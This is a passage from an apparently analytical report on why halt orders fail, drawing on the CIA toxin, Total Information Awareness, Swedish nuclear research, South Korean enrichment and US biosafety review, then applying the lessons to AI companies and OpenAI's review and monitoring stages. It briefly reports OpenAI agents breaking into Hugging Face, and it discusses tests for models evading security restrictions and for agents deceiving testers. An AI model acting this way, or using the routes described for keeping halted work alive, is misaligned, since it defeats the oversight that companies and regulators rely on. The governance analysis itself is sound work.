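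The argument about chemicals had some basis, since the White House had described toxins as chemical substances in its announcement. But as Senator Walter Mondale pointed out, the White House renounced toxins in the same announcement, and Gordon had treated the toxin in his own memorandum as something the order might cover. Gordon conceded that it was a "gray area". He could have asked someone with more authority, as he had on 16 February, but he did not ask again when the toxin became available to him.

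Nobody at the CIA did any research with the toxin, but the agency continued to store it and so kept the ability to use it. When the containers were discovered, they held about 11 grams, more than twice what Gordon thought he had accepted, and the surplus apparently belonged to the Army. Schantz estimated that the 11 grams were a third of all the shellfish toxin ever made and enough to kill 55,000 people by injection, though Gordon objected that each person would have to be injected individually.

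Gordon's branch and Fort Detrick both kept poor records. The branch did not log the toxin when it arrived and never took an inventory of the vault, a room of about 8 by 10 feet. At Fort Detrick, two lists drawn up a day apart in February 1970 showed very different amounts of shellfish toxin. Schantz asked the division that held the stock for whatever it had left, to use in public health research. It gave him a tenth of a gram, and he assumed that was all there was.

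Accounts conflict over who decided to keep the toxin. Karamessines testified that he told Gottlieb to end the programme and return anything in CIA custody to Fort Detrick for destruction, and that Gottlieb later reported having done so. Helms believed that the whole stock was at Fort Detrick and did not check. When Church asked who had told him that the toxins were gone, Helms replied that he had read about it in the newspapers. Gordon said that he and his two colleagues made the decision and told nobody above them, not even Gottlieb.

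William Colby, CIA director by the time of the hearings, gave a different order of events in *Statement by W. E. Colby Director of Central Intelligence* (1975). He said the branch chief already had the toxin when his superior told him to go to Fort Detrick and have the CIA's materials destroyed. The branch chief delivered the instruction but left out the toxin. On this account, Gordon worked round an order to destroy the materials, whereas on his own account he closed the project in good faith and then accepted an unexpected offer. The project officer could not remember the toxin arriving at all, and there was no log to settle the matter.

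The officials who wrote the order may not have known that the CIA had anything to destroy. Helms did not recall mentioning the CIA's stock to the National Security Council group that studied the question, and he said he would not normally have revealed a secret activity to such a group. Inside the CIA, only two or three officers at any time had clearance for the Fort Detrick work. This secrecy protected the project from foreign spies, but it also left almost nobody able to notice that part of it had survived.

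Colby had repeatedly told CIA employees to report past activities that might now look questionable, and in late April 1975 an officer with no direct part in the project mentioned its link with Fort Detrick. People who knew the project believed that the Army had destroyed everything, but nobody could find a record confirming this. The CIA therefore searched its laboratories and found the toxin on 20 May. It informed the White House and Congress, and public hearings followed in September.

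Colby concluded that the controls "seem to have existed but not to have been applied". His conclusion is generous to the CIA, because the testimony describes no written order below Karamessines, no log, no inventory and no check that anyone had complied.

### Total Information Awareness

In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, opened an Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser. Its best-known project, Total Information Awareness, was meant to detect terrorist plots by looking for patterns in huge collections of data, possibly including the travel and financial records of ordinary Americans. After a public outcry the Pentagon changed "Total" to "Terrorism" in the project's name, but the project was still stopped.

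Congress cut off the funding in September 2003, in section 8131 of the Department of Defense Appropriations Act for 2004. In the accompanying report, House and Senate negotiators directed the Pentagon to close the office immediately. The order had a clear recipient, DARPA, which closed the office.

The same section made an exception, however, for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which Congress described in a classified annex and paid for through the intelligence budget. Agencies could use these tools only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. The negotiators also let DARPA keep a few projects that were less controversial, such as automatic translation and war games.

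In 2006, the journalist Shane Harris reported in *TIA Lives On*, an article in National Journal, that two of the project's most important components had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, which sponsored research for the intelligence agencies and had its offices at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA). One was the prototype system intended to link the project's tools, which was renamed Basketball. The other was Genoa II, software to help analysts and officials anticipate attacks, which was renamed Topsail. Much of the work stayed with the same contractors.

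The members of Congress who wrote the classified annex presumably knew what it covered, but few others did. Senator Ron Wyden had helped lead the campaign against the project and sat on the Senate's intelligence committee, yet at a public hearing in February 2006 he asked officials whether Poindexter's programmes were continuing somewhere else. The director of national intelligence and the director of the FBI said they did not know. Michael Hayden, who had recently run the NSA, asked to answer in closed session.

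The transfer was probably legal. Congress had closed one office and one named programme while expressly paying for related tools elsewhere, and it could move work from one agency to another. However, news reports described the programme as dead, and anyone who looked up section 8131 would have learnt that some exception existed, but not which components had survived, where they were or what they were called. Because the annex is secret, outsiders also cannot check whether the agencies kept to the limits on using the tools.

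If the proper committees knew, this was an approved transfer and not a covert programme in the sense used here. Most people still could not recognise it as a transfer, partly because of the new names. No public reckoning followed Harris's article. The research body soon changed its name too, and in 2007 it became part of a new intelligence research agency.

### Sweden's protection research

Sweden's National Defence Research Institute (FOA) began nuclear weapons research in 1945, and by 1958 it knew enough for parliament to decide whether to build a bomb. FOA prepared a plan for either decision, according to *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter 2001), a history based on FOA's declassified files. If parliament approved the bomb, FOA would start a "device programme" with 395 staff, at a cost of about 120 million kronor. Otherwise, it would start a "protection programme" to study how to defend the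 country against nuclear attack, with 283 staff and a cost of 100 million kronor. The protection programme also involved producing plutonium, but not weapons-grade plutonium.

In July 1958 parliament chose the protection programme without ruling out a bomb for good. The governing Social Democrats were split, so the government postponed the decision while preserving Sweden's "freedom of action". Until parliament decided otherwise, FOA could do no research aimed directly at designing a weapon.

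This gave FOA two tasks that were hard to combine. It had to stay away from design, but it also had to keep Sweden able to choose a bomb in a few years' time, which required fairly exact knowledge of how to make one and what it would cost. For the 1960/61 budget year, FOA asked for a further 5.6 million kronor to gather information for designing a weapon, and the government refused. The government's directive to FOA that year was stricter than the 1958 decision and prohibited research directed towards "basic technical and economic information for the manufacture and testing of nuclear weapons".

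Such information still kept arriving. In September 1959 FOA had asked AE, the company developing Sweden's civilian reactors, to look into producing weapons-grade plutonium. AE delivered several reports in the spring and summer of 1960 that covered costs and staffing and included a detailed study of a plutonium factory. More reports on production at two planned reactors followed in 1961. Meanwhile, FOA had given the aircraft maker SAAB the external dimensions of a 50-kiloton device so that SAAB could study a missile that might carry it, and had advised the head of the army on the smallest gun that could fire a nuclear shell.

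The armed forces' Supreme Commander also ordered his own studies, with FOA's help. One group reported in February 1962 that a hundred tactical weapons would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor, depending on the reactor and on how the forces meant to deliver them. The directive bound FOA but not the Supreme Commander. Jonter therefore considers a charitable reading in which FOA's scientists switched from protection research to advising the commander whenever he asked them a question. They could then use what they learnt in either role in the other. Jonter points out that this would make the purpose of the restriction hard to see.

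From the 1962/63 budget year, the prohibition no longer appeared in the government's directives. Nobody has found a document explaining why. Jonter thinks the government wanted the research to continue but did not dare ask parliament to approve it, because opposition to the bomb had grown and parliament might have refused.

The defence minister, Sven Andersson, was deeply involved in military planning, and Jonter concludes that he must have known what was going on. Parliament's defence committee had the right to see the secret papers, but most members of parliament never looked into the matter. The work was therefore hidden from the public and many politicians, but not from everyone who could have stopped it.

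Money and materials did more than the directives to stop the Swedish bomb. Cheap enriched uranium from the United States came with American inspections, so Sweden could not secretly use the same reactors for weapons. In 1966 the government rejected FOA's plan for further preparations, and in 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounce nuclear weapons.

The public learnt the details in 1985, after Christer Larsson, a journalist at the technical magazine Ny Teknik, had spent a year obtaining secret documents and doing hundreds of interviews. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sweden Launches Probe of Nuclear Weapons Report*, the magazine alleged that the government and the military had defied parliament and planned to produce ten bombs a year. FOA confirmed that it had set off ten explosions involving plutonium in 1972. It said these were part of approved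 protection research and tested how ordinary explosives affect plutonium, and that the plutonium itself had not detonated. The government denied having nuclear weapons and appointed Olof Forssberg, a senior lawyer at the defence ministry, to investigate.

Forssberg reported in 1987 that FOA had stayed within its limits. According to the inquiry, as quoted by Jonter, parliament had imposed "no absolute ban" on activity whose results might also help to produce a weapon. FOA could do whatever it needed to understand the effects of nuclear weapons, even if it also learnt something about design, but it could not do research aimed directly at design.

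Jonter agrees with much of this, but considers Larsson's claim that parliament was misled exaggerated. He still finds that FOA overstepped the limits at least a couple of times between 1958 and 1962, above all by commissioning the plutonium studies. The example is persuasive, because a defence planner needs to know what an enemy's bomb would do to a Swedish town, but it is hard to see how the running costs of a Swedish plutonium factory would help. FOA commissioned the studies before the stricter directive of 1960, so part of the breach was a failure to cancel work already under way. Anders Fröman, a former FOA scientist who read Jonter's draft, did not accept its conclusions about protection research, so people who know the files well still disagree about where the limits were.

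### South Korea's uranium experiments

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power stations and to around 90% for a typical weapon. Because the same technique can serve both purposes, countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty must report their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to check. South Korea accepted this duty in 1975. In a 1992 joint declaration with North Korea, it also promised not to possess enrichment facilities.

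The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes uranium enrichment at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, a state laboratory in Daejeon. Scientists there were using lasers to separate the isotopes of metals such as gadolinium, which was legitimate work. In early 2000 they used the same equipment on uranium. They began with 3.5 kilograms of uranium metal and produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, far too little for a weapon. The enrichment averaged about 10% but reached 77% in some of the material.

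In August 2004, the South Korean government told the IAEA that it had discovered the experiments only that June, and that the scientists had acted without its knowledge or permission. Some 14 scientists took part and the institute's president authorised the work, so the project was hidden only from the ministry above the institute and from outside inspectors. South Korea later acknowledged at least ten related experiments between 1993 and 2000.

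According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the laboratory did not tell the science ministry until late June 2004, apparently because it thought it could conceal such a small quantity. Until then the ministry could not report the material to the IAEA, so the laboratory's silence put South Korea in breach of its agreement.

The government may have known more than it claimed. In December 2002 and April 2003 the IAEA asked to visit the laser centre, and South Korea refused both times. It allowed a visit in March 2004 but no sampling, and still insisted that the laser programme had used no nuclear material. The uranium metal used in the laser work came from a batch of about 154 kilograms that the country had produced in the 1980s and never declared. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that the government itself deceived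 the inspectors and avoided punishment because it was not Iran.

The refusals do not prove that, since officials may have believed the institute's assurances and resented the intrusion. The IAEA recorded the government's explanation without endorsing it, and said it would investigate further who had authorised the experiments.

The experiments came to light because of a new duty to disclose. In February 2004 South Korea became subject to an additional agreement that required a much fuller account of its nuclear research and gave inspectors wider access. The experiments were discovered in June, while the first declaration under this agreement was due, and the government reported them when it submitted the declaration in August.

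An older secret experiment, in which South Korean scientists separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982, took longer to emerge. In 1997 inspectors found two particles containing plutonium at a research reactor in Seoul. They asked for an explanation in 1999 but got no admission. Further samples confirmed the finding in 2003, and South Korea acknowledged the experiment the following March. No operating records remained, and the explanation was that the scientists had been curious.

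The IAEA concluded that the quantities were not significant but that the failure to report them was "a matter of serious concern". It found no sign that the experiments had continued. Inspectors sealed the main parts of the dismantled equipment, and South Korea corrected its reports. The Japan Times Weekly's *South Korea* (2004) describes the IAEA governing board's criticism as relatively mild, partly because the country cooperated once the facts were known.

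### Five routes by which work survives

The cases vary widely in seriousness, but the work survived in ordinary ways that could occur in almost any large organisation. The table lists these ways alongside possible equivalents at Larkfield, the invented AI company.

| Route | In the government cases | At Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| The order is not passed down | Helms and Karamessines instructed Gottlieb orally; Gordon says nothing reached him | The head of research tells the managers at a meeting, and one of them is away |
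| Nobody has a list of the material | The CIA's vault; South Korea's undeclared uranium metal | Old copies of the code and trained weights sit in folders that no register covers |
| People read an exception widely | Swedish "protection" research; Gordon's emphasis on "military" programmes | "Safety testing" remains allowed, and a team labels a long training run as a test |
| The work moves and changes its name | Two parts of Total Information Awareness become Basketball and Topsail | The method reappears as a feature of the customer-service project |
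| Someone acts on local initiative | Fort Detrick's telephone call; the institute president's approval in Daejeon | A team leader approves a small run without asking anyone |

These routes often work together. The CIA's toxin survived because the order stopped somewhere above Gordon, a qualifying word seemed to exempt him, and a helpful person at Fort Detrick telephoned. If any one of these had been absent, the toxin might have been destroyed. Gordon testified that if an order to search for and destroy the CIA's biological agents had reached him, he would have been "a darned fool" not to search the laboratory. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the contrast with Fort Detrick, where staff did see the text, makes it believable.

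The unilateralist's curse is also clearest in cases of local initiative. Several people at Fort Detrick and the CIA had some control over the toxin, and most of them were content to see it destroyed. It survived because one person offered it to a small group that wanted it. Neither needed anyone else's agreement, and both could tell themselves that they were preserving something valuable.

The exceptions are more awkward because there were good reasons for them. Sweden needed to know how to protect itself from nuclear weapons, and intelligence agencies need software. A ban with no exceptions would have stopped useful work and probably would not have passed. The trouble came from defining the permitted work by its purpose. The same calculation can be done for protection or for weapon design, and an observer cannot tell which from the result. Limits on things that can be counted or seen, such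 as the grade of plutonium, are much easier to check. Jonter's strongest evidence against FOA concerns cost estimates for a factory, and it is strong because those estimates have only one plausible use.

Routine checks exposed none of the four programmes. The toxin came to light because a new director asked employees to report old secrets, and journalists uncovered the Swedish and American programmes. In South Korea, a deadline for a full declaration seems to have forced the institute to disclose its work. Disclosure took from about two and a half years, for the transfer of Total Information Awareness, to more than two decades, for the Swedish studies and the Korean plutonium. Requesting a complete account evidently worked better than waiting for someone to volunteer one, though two cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

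### How far the lessons carry over to companies

In each of these cases, something survived and somebody later found it, so they cannot show how often stop orders fail. Nixon's order mostly worked. The stocks the Army listed for destruction included 220 pounds of anthrax, and Colby testified that Army records showed that it had destroyed the materials it held for the CIA, apart from the toxin and a trace of cobra venom. Wampler says the CIA had a larger illicit stock, including anthrax and smallpox, which is hard to reconcile with Colby's account. The branch that did not comply had a handful of staff and no instructions, whereas the Army was a large organisation with written instructions and a public deadline.

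A company has some advantages over a state. Its chief executive can send the same written order to every employee in an afternoon, dismiss those who ignore it and cut off their computer access. Parliament could do none of this to FOA's scientists, and Congress and the Pentagon, unlike a company's departments, are separate centres of power. An AI company's computers can also keep records automatically, whereas Gordon's vault depended on somebody writing things down.

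Secrecy can cause similar problems at AI companies, which restrict information to protect it from rivals and thieves. A team under such restrictions may hear that a method is off limits without hearing why, or may not hear at all. A similar gap between teams hampered OpenAI's security response in July 2026. An engineer could also rely on the words "intended for deployment" in a company's announcement of a pause, as Gordon relied on the word "military" in Nixon's announcement.

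In other respects, the government cases make the problem look easier than it would be at an AI company. Shellfish toxin was so hard to produce that 11 grams was a third of all that had ever existed. If the CIA had destroyed it, anyone who wanted more would have needed a new supply and a difficult purification process, but deleting one copy of a model's weights achieves nothing if another copy exists. Like weights, the toxin did not degrade in storage. Schantz had tested a sample about twenty years old and found it as potent as when he made it, so the toxin stayed dangerous even if its custodian did nothing.

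Hidden work at a company might also stay hidden longer. Larsson and Jonter could reconstruct the Swedish programme because a public agency had kept its papers and eventually had to release them. Church could summon the CIA's former director and question him under oath, and the IAEA could take samples from a laboratory in Seoul. A private company normally keeps its files private and may lawfully delete many of them after a few years. The shortage of well-documented corporate cases is therefore weak evidence that such cases are rare.

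Sweden's dilemma is probably the one that AI companies are most likely to repeat. A company that pauses a dangerous method usually wants to be able to resume it if the risks turn out to be manageable or a rival goes ahead. Someone then has to keep the code working and the knowledge up to date, which requires running the method from time to time. FOA was in this position for eight years, forbidden to do the design work that its mission required. A company that pauses a method in this way needs to specify which preparations are allowed, in terms that someone else can check, and who has to approve anything beyond them.

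## Institutional review of dangerous biological research

For nearly fifty years, American biologists have had rules about who must approve dangerous work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, issued its first guidelines on genetic engineering in the 1970s, and universities set up committees to apply them. Most members of these committees work for the institution whose research they review, so the system is much like a company reviewing its own work.

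Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but somebody could misuse its results to cause serious harm. In *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes gain-of-function research as altering an infectious agent or toxin so that it causes more disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. Scientists do this to predict how a virus might evolve, or to design vaccines. The two categories overlap, but the worry with dual-use research is mainly that someone could misuse the findings, while an altered virus could also escape and cause harm by itself.

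### How a university reviews an experiment

Suppose a virologist seeks federal funding to test a new drug by growing a virus in its presence. She does not intend to make the virus resistant, but it might evolve resistance during the experiment. Her case falls under the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the United States Government (2026) issued in July.

Before applying, the researcher has to decide whether the experiment is "dangerous gain-of-function research" and confirm the answer in writing. The definition has two parts. The research must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, which include a more harmful or transmissible agent, resistance to treatment, a change in the hosts it infects and the re-creation of an extinct agent. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital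 admissions that overwhelms the health system. Federal money cannot support research that meets both parts. If the research only has the potential to meet them, an agency can still fund it after further review. "Potential" here means that experts would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, so a remote technical possibility doesn't count.

Once our virologist decides that her project has this potential, she takes it to her university's institutional review entity, which handles dual-use questions. The entity has at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest in the project. Together they write an initial analysis of risks and benefits, and a designated university official certifies that the application is truthful. The funding agency therefore learns of the risk when the application arrives.

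If the agency is interested, it asks for a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must show how the researcher will change the experiment so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place; describing how to do such research safely is not enough. A single national review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in an emergency or a case critical to national security. The agency makes the final decision.

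The institutional biosafety committee, by contrast, judges whether the laboratory can contain the organism. Any institution that has NIH support and works with engineered genetic material must have one. The committee considers the facilities, the staff's training and the biosafety level, which runs from 1 to 4, with 4 for the most dangerous agents. An experiment might satisfy this committee because the laboratory is excellent and still fail the dual-use review because the results would be dangerous whoever had them.

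Several people can stop the work once it has started, but each has a blind spot.

| Who | Power or duty to stop work | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Must halt at once if the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, and notify the university and the funder within 24 hours | Has to notice the problem and admit it |
| Biosafety committee | Can refuse or withdraw approval | For now, NIH's rules cover only work with engineered genetic material |
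| Institutional review entity | Checks the mitigation plan at least once a year and can revise it | Has no express power under the policy to order a halt |
| Funding agency | Can suspend or end funding | Cannot cut off money that comes from elsewhere |

An investigator who fails to recognise and report dangerous biological research, or who knowingly makes a false declaration, can lose current funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The government may also treat the violation as the university's own, which gives the university a reason to check that its investigators comply.

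### From a pause to a ban

These rules are the latest of several attempts. In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked scientists already doing such work to pause voluntarily. Agency heads could make exceptions for work that public health or national security urgently required. When the pause ended in December 2017, NIH director Francis Collins said that it had initially halted 21 projects and that NIH had made exceptions for ten of them.

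Critics thought the pause had other gaps. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID, kept funding gain-of-function research on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Anthony Fauci, who ran NIAID, denied that this work met the official definition. Axios (2024) notes that the technical meaning of "gain-of-function" is disputed. A funder and its critics can therefore disagree about whether a pause covered a given experiment.

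In 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review panel in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department. According to Reason, the panel considered only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2023), which advises the government, found that the review policy could miss some research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It also found that investigators and institutions had too small a role in identifying such work, and recommended judging projects by what they might produce, regardless of method.

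A US policy issued in May 2024 brought dual-use research and enhanced pathogens under one set of rules. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that it vastly expanded the list of agents and experiments needing review and heavily burdened researchers and reviewers. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded research that could be dangerous gain-of-function work and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The replacement took more than fourteen months. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff judged the 2024 policy, write that the government introduced it and then quickly rescinded it.

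The 2026 policy bans funding for the most dangerous category of research, which earlier policies only reviewed more closely. It also applies to any biological agent, while earlier rules relied on lists.

Only part of this system was working in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, keeps flagged projects on hold until the national review body exists and NIH has issued instructions. The deadlines, counted from 20 July, were 18 October for the review body and 17 November for the instructions, although another passage of the policy allows agencies 180 days. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review entities. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed NIH's instructions as pending.

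Meanwhile, the older biosafety rules remained in force. They require institutions to report significant accidents and violations within thirty days, and some laboratory exposures immediately. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with rules that would cover all biohazards, including natural as well as engineered disease agents (NIH 2026, table of changes). The comment period closed on 19 October.

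### The mpox proposal at NIAID

In 2022 Bernard Moss, a scientist at NIAID, told Science magazine about a plan to put genes from a more lethal strain of the mpox (formerly monkeypox) virus into a less lethal one. The House Energy and Commerce Committee began asking about the plan that October. Its Republican staff published an interim report in June 2024, which the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans accuse HHS of lying about lethal mpox project* summarises. According to the report, the experiment could have produced a virus that killed 10% to 15% of the people it infected.

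Officials and Moss first told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that nobody had formally proposed or planned the experiment. The committee's *E&C Republicans Press HHS and NIH over Withheld Documents* lists two letters and a set of written statements saying so between April and September 2023. But minutes show that NIH's biosafety committee had approved the project on 30 June 2015. HHS conceded this only after the House committee threatened a subpoena, according to The Hill's *House GOP says health officials misled investigation of mpox research*. An HHS spokesperson replied that the experiment "was never conducted, which the committee knows". But according to the staff report, officials had produced no documents to support this, and NIH had withdrawn the approval only after the questions began.

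The minutes are good evidence that the proposal was real and that the early denials were wrong. Neither the minutes nor anything the investigation made public shows that anyone carried it out. The dispute was not resolved because the committee's records covered approvals but not what happened afterwards. An approval apparently stood for seven years or more without anyone having to record whether the work had begun, finished or been dropped. NIH still had better records than the CIA, which had not logged its toxin, because investigators could at least find out who had approved what.

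The rules at the time also didn't cover the proposal. It was approved during the funding pause, which didn't apply to mpox. The Washington Examiner points out that mpox was also outside the official category of pathogens with pandemic potential, so the experiment would not have needed enhanced review. The 2026 policy, which applies to every agent and to the government's own scientists, would probably cover the experiment.

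NIAID employed the scientist and paid for the research, and a committee within its parent agency reviewed it. The House committee concluded that NIAID could not be trusted to oversee its own research on pathogens, and the House committee's staff suggested that an independent board approve gain-of-function experiments. One party's staff reached these conclusions during a bitter argument about the origins of COVID-19, but the conflict of interest they describe would exist even if NIAID had acted in good faith.

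### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a study of why the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus caused milder disease than earlier variants. They had put omicron's spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells, onto the original strain. The hybrid killed eight of ten mice bred to be highly susceptible. The original strain killed all the mice that received it, and omicron killed none.

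The university's biosafety committee, which included members of the local community, had approved the experiment, and so had Boston's public health agency. NIAID had not reviewed it. Emily Erbelding, a NIAID official, told the news site STAT that the team's grant applications had not described this work and that the institute should have heard about it beforehand. The university replied that it had no duty to consult the institute, because it had paid for the experiments itself and NIAID's grants had supported only tools and methods the team used.

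The university and the critics also disagreed about whether the virus had gained function. The university compared the hybrid with the original strain and said it was less dangerous. Critics compared it with omicron, the variant then circulating, and said it was more lethal. A rule against making an agent "more harmful" needs to specify what the agent is being compared with, or each side can choose the comparison that suits it.

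US government policy now requires a university that receives federal life science funds to evaluate all its life science research, whoever pays for it. But the university has to report potential or actual dangerous gain-of-function work only once a year if the work isn't federally funded. Under this rule, NIAID would have learned of the Boston experiment, though possibly months after it ended. If the experiment had been federally funded, the researchers would have had 24 hours to report it once they realised that it might meet the definition.

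### Weak points in the design

The investigator first declares whether her experiment needs review. It makes sense to ask her, because she knows the experiment best, but she also wants the grant and presumably thinks the project is worthwhile. The unilateralist's curse implies that people who propose a risky experiment tend to be those who have underestimated its risks. If she answers yes, the project goes through two rounds of analysis and about three months of national review, all of which it avoids if she answers no and nobody objects.

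The policy tries to correct this by having the funding agency check the declarations in any proposal it is considering. The national review body may also audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year, chosen at random. At that maximum, a wrong "no" has a 75% chance of escaping the audit. A laboratory that gave one wrong "no" a year for four years would have about a 68% chance of having at least one of them audited (1 − 0.75⁴). But the body doesn't have to audit any, and an auditor who reads only the investigator's description may make the same mistake.

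The local reviewers are not fully independent either. The conflict-of-interest rule excludes people with a stake in the project, but a professor on the review entity still works for a university that wants the grant, and may later need the investigator's vote on another matter. NIH's biosafety guidelines require at least two members from outside the institution, but for the dual-use review, the new policy only encourages universities to include local people. Publicity may help a little. Since June 2025, NIH has posted the membership of biosafety committees and expected institutions to publish the committees' minutes.

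Research without federal funding remains the largest gap in oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no overarching federal law sets enforceable penalties for breaches of laboratory safety, and that privately funded research mostly escapes the rules. The partial exception is a programme that controls who may possess, use and transfer certain agents and toxins. A company that takes no federal money can therefore do much of this research without telling anyone. The 2026 policy encourages such companies to adopt similar reviews and warns that not doing so may affect their chances of later federal funding, but its drafters acknowledge that a complete ban would need legislation.

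### Scientists' objections

Many scientists think that the new rules will stop harmless or useful work. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the 2025 order led to 40 projects being halted, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins University, told the magazine behind the article that the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thought the policy was so uncertain that it could turn out too strict or too loose.

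The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories were broad enough to hinder the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in facilities and training so that scientists could do the work safely.

Officials reply that the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the announcement from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, presents it as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. The policy allows the development of essential medical products, and reviewers are supposed to weigh a project's medical benefits against its possible harm. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of risky virology, approves of making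 investigators responsible and defends the broad wording, arguing that no list can anticipate everything biologists might try.

A fixed list would have missed the mpox proposal, as the earlier rules did, but a rule based on outcomes requires judgement in every case. In 2025 the government halted projects before the body meant to make those judgements existed. Tuberculosis drug research can easily fall under the outcome about resistance to treatment, even where the second part of the definition would probably clear it. The suspended researchers had to wait for officials to write instructions, and the officials lost little by being late. A fixed date for reviewing each suspended project would have made the delay less damaging.

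### What a company could adopt

Some of these arrangements need no outside funder. A company could require every project leader to declare in writing whether their work might produce any of a short list of dangerous outcomes, and have someone outside the unit check a random sample of the "no" answers. At Larkfield, the list might include an agent that deceives its testers. The product team would then have to declare its plans even if its model was smaller than the one named in the stop order.

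The duty to halt after an unexpected result and report it within 24 hours would also transfer to Larkfield, but the report would need to reach every unit with a copy of the method. In biology, the duty applies to the investigator's own project, and the policy does not expressly require a warning to other laboratories working with the same agent.

Institutions should also keep updating approval records after approving a project. An end date and a short closing entry, even just "never started", would have taken almost no effort and settled much of the argument over mpox.

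Making funding conditional on review could work better in a company than it does in government. Boston University could pay for its experiment from another source, but Larkfield's units all get their computing from the company, which could refuse to allocate any to a project that has not completed review. The condition would have to cover standing research allowances, like that of the group of four, as well as new requests.

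A company can't easily reproduce the funder's independence from the project. NIH can refuse a grant and give the money to another university, whereas the Larkfield executive who allocates computing may depend on the product team's launch for this year's revenue. Moving the decision to another department would not remove that pressure if both departments answer to the same executive. For the riskiest projects, the reviewer would need to report to the board or come from outside the company, and be able to reject a project without losing pay or position.

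## How AI companies review training, testing and internal use

At AI companies, as at Larkfield, the people who judge a risky project often answer to an executive who wants it finished. OpenAI is a useful example of how a company tries to deal with this, because it has published a good deal about who decides what. It changed its arrangements several times after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

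### From research to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in isolated computing environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment, people outside the company also get access. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

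日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news site's account of the same document, reports that a model deployed internally can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. This access makes the move into internal deployment the most important step here. Before allowing it, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether a monitor can follow its reasoning. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting round a security restriction. Others replay records of employees' past work with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to see how the new model tends to behave. Before release, OpenAI requires further tests, including some by outsiders for the most capable models, and staff review any warnings from the period of internal use.

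Research can be riskier than later stages, partly because an internal experiment can be bigger than anything a company offers to customers. 日本時事新聞 reports, for example, that OpenAI once set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. An internal experiment may also use a model that has not yet had its safety training.

OpenAI's main advisers are the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Its powers come from the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's rules for models that could cause severe harm. The group receives a Capabilities Report on whether a model has reached a dangerous level of skill in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI research. If it has, the group also receives a Safeguards Report on how OpenAI would prevent the harm. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for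 more evidence or propose stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the advisory group's chair and members for one-year terms. It can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". There is a case for this rule, because a group that could delay its advice indefinitely would have an unintended veto. But members who depend on the chief executive for reappointment have some reason to avoid disagreeing with the chief executive.

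OpenAI's board sits above the chief executive and can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. Tweakers' Dutch news report *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* describes how OpenAI made the committee an independent board committee with the power to delay a release until the model meets safety criteria. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI also promised the full board periodic safety briefings. These powers are considerable, but they can be used only on decisions the committee hears about.

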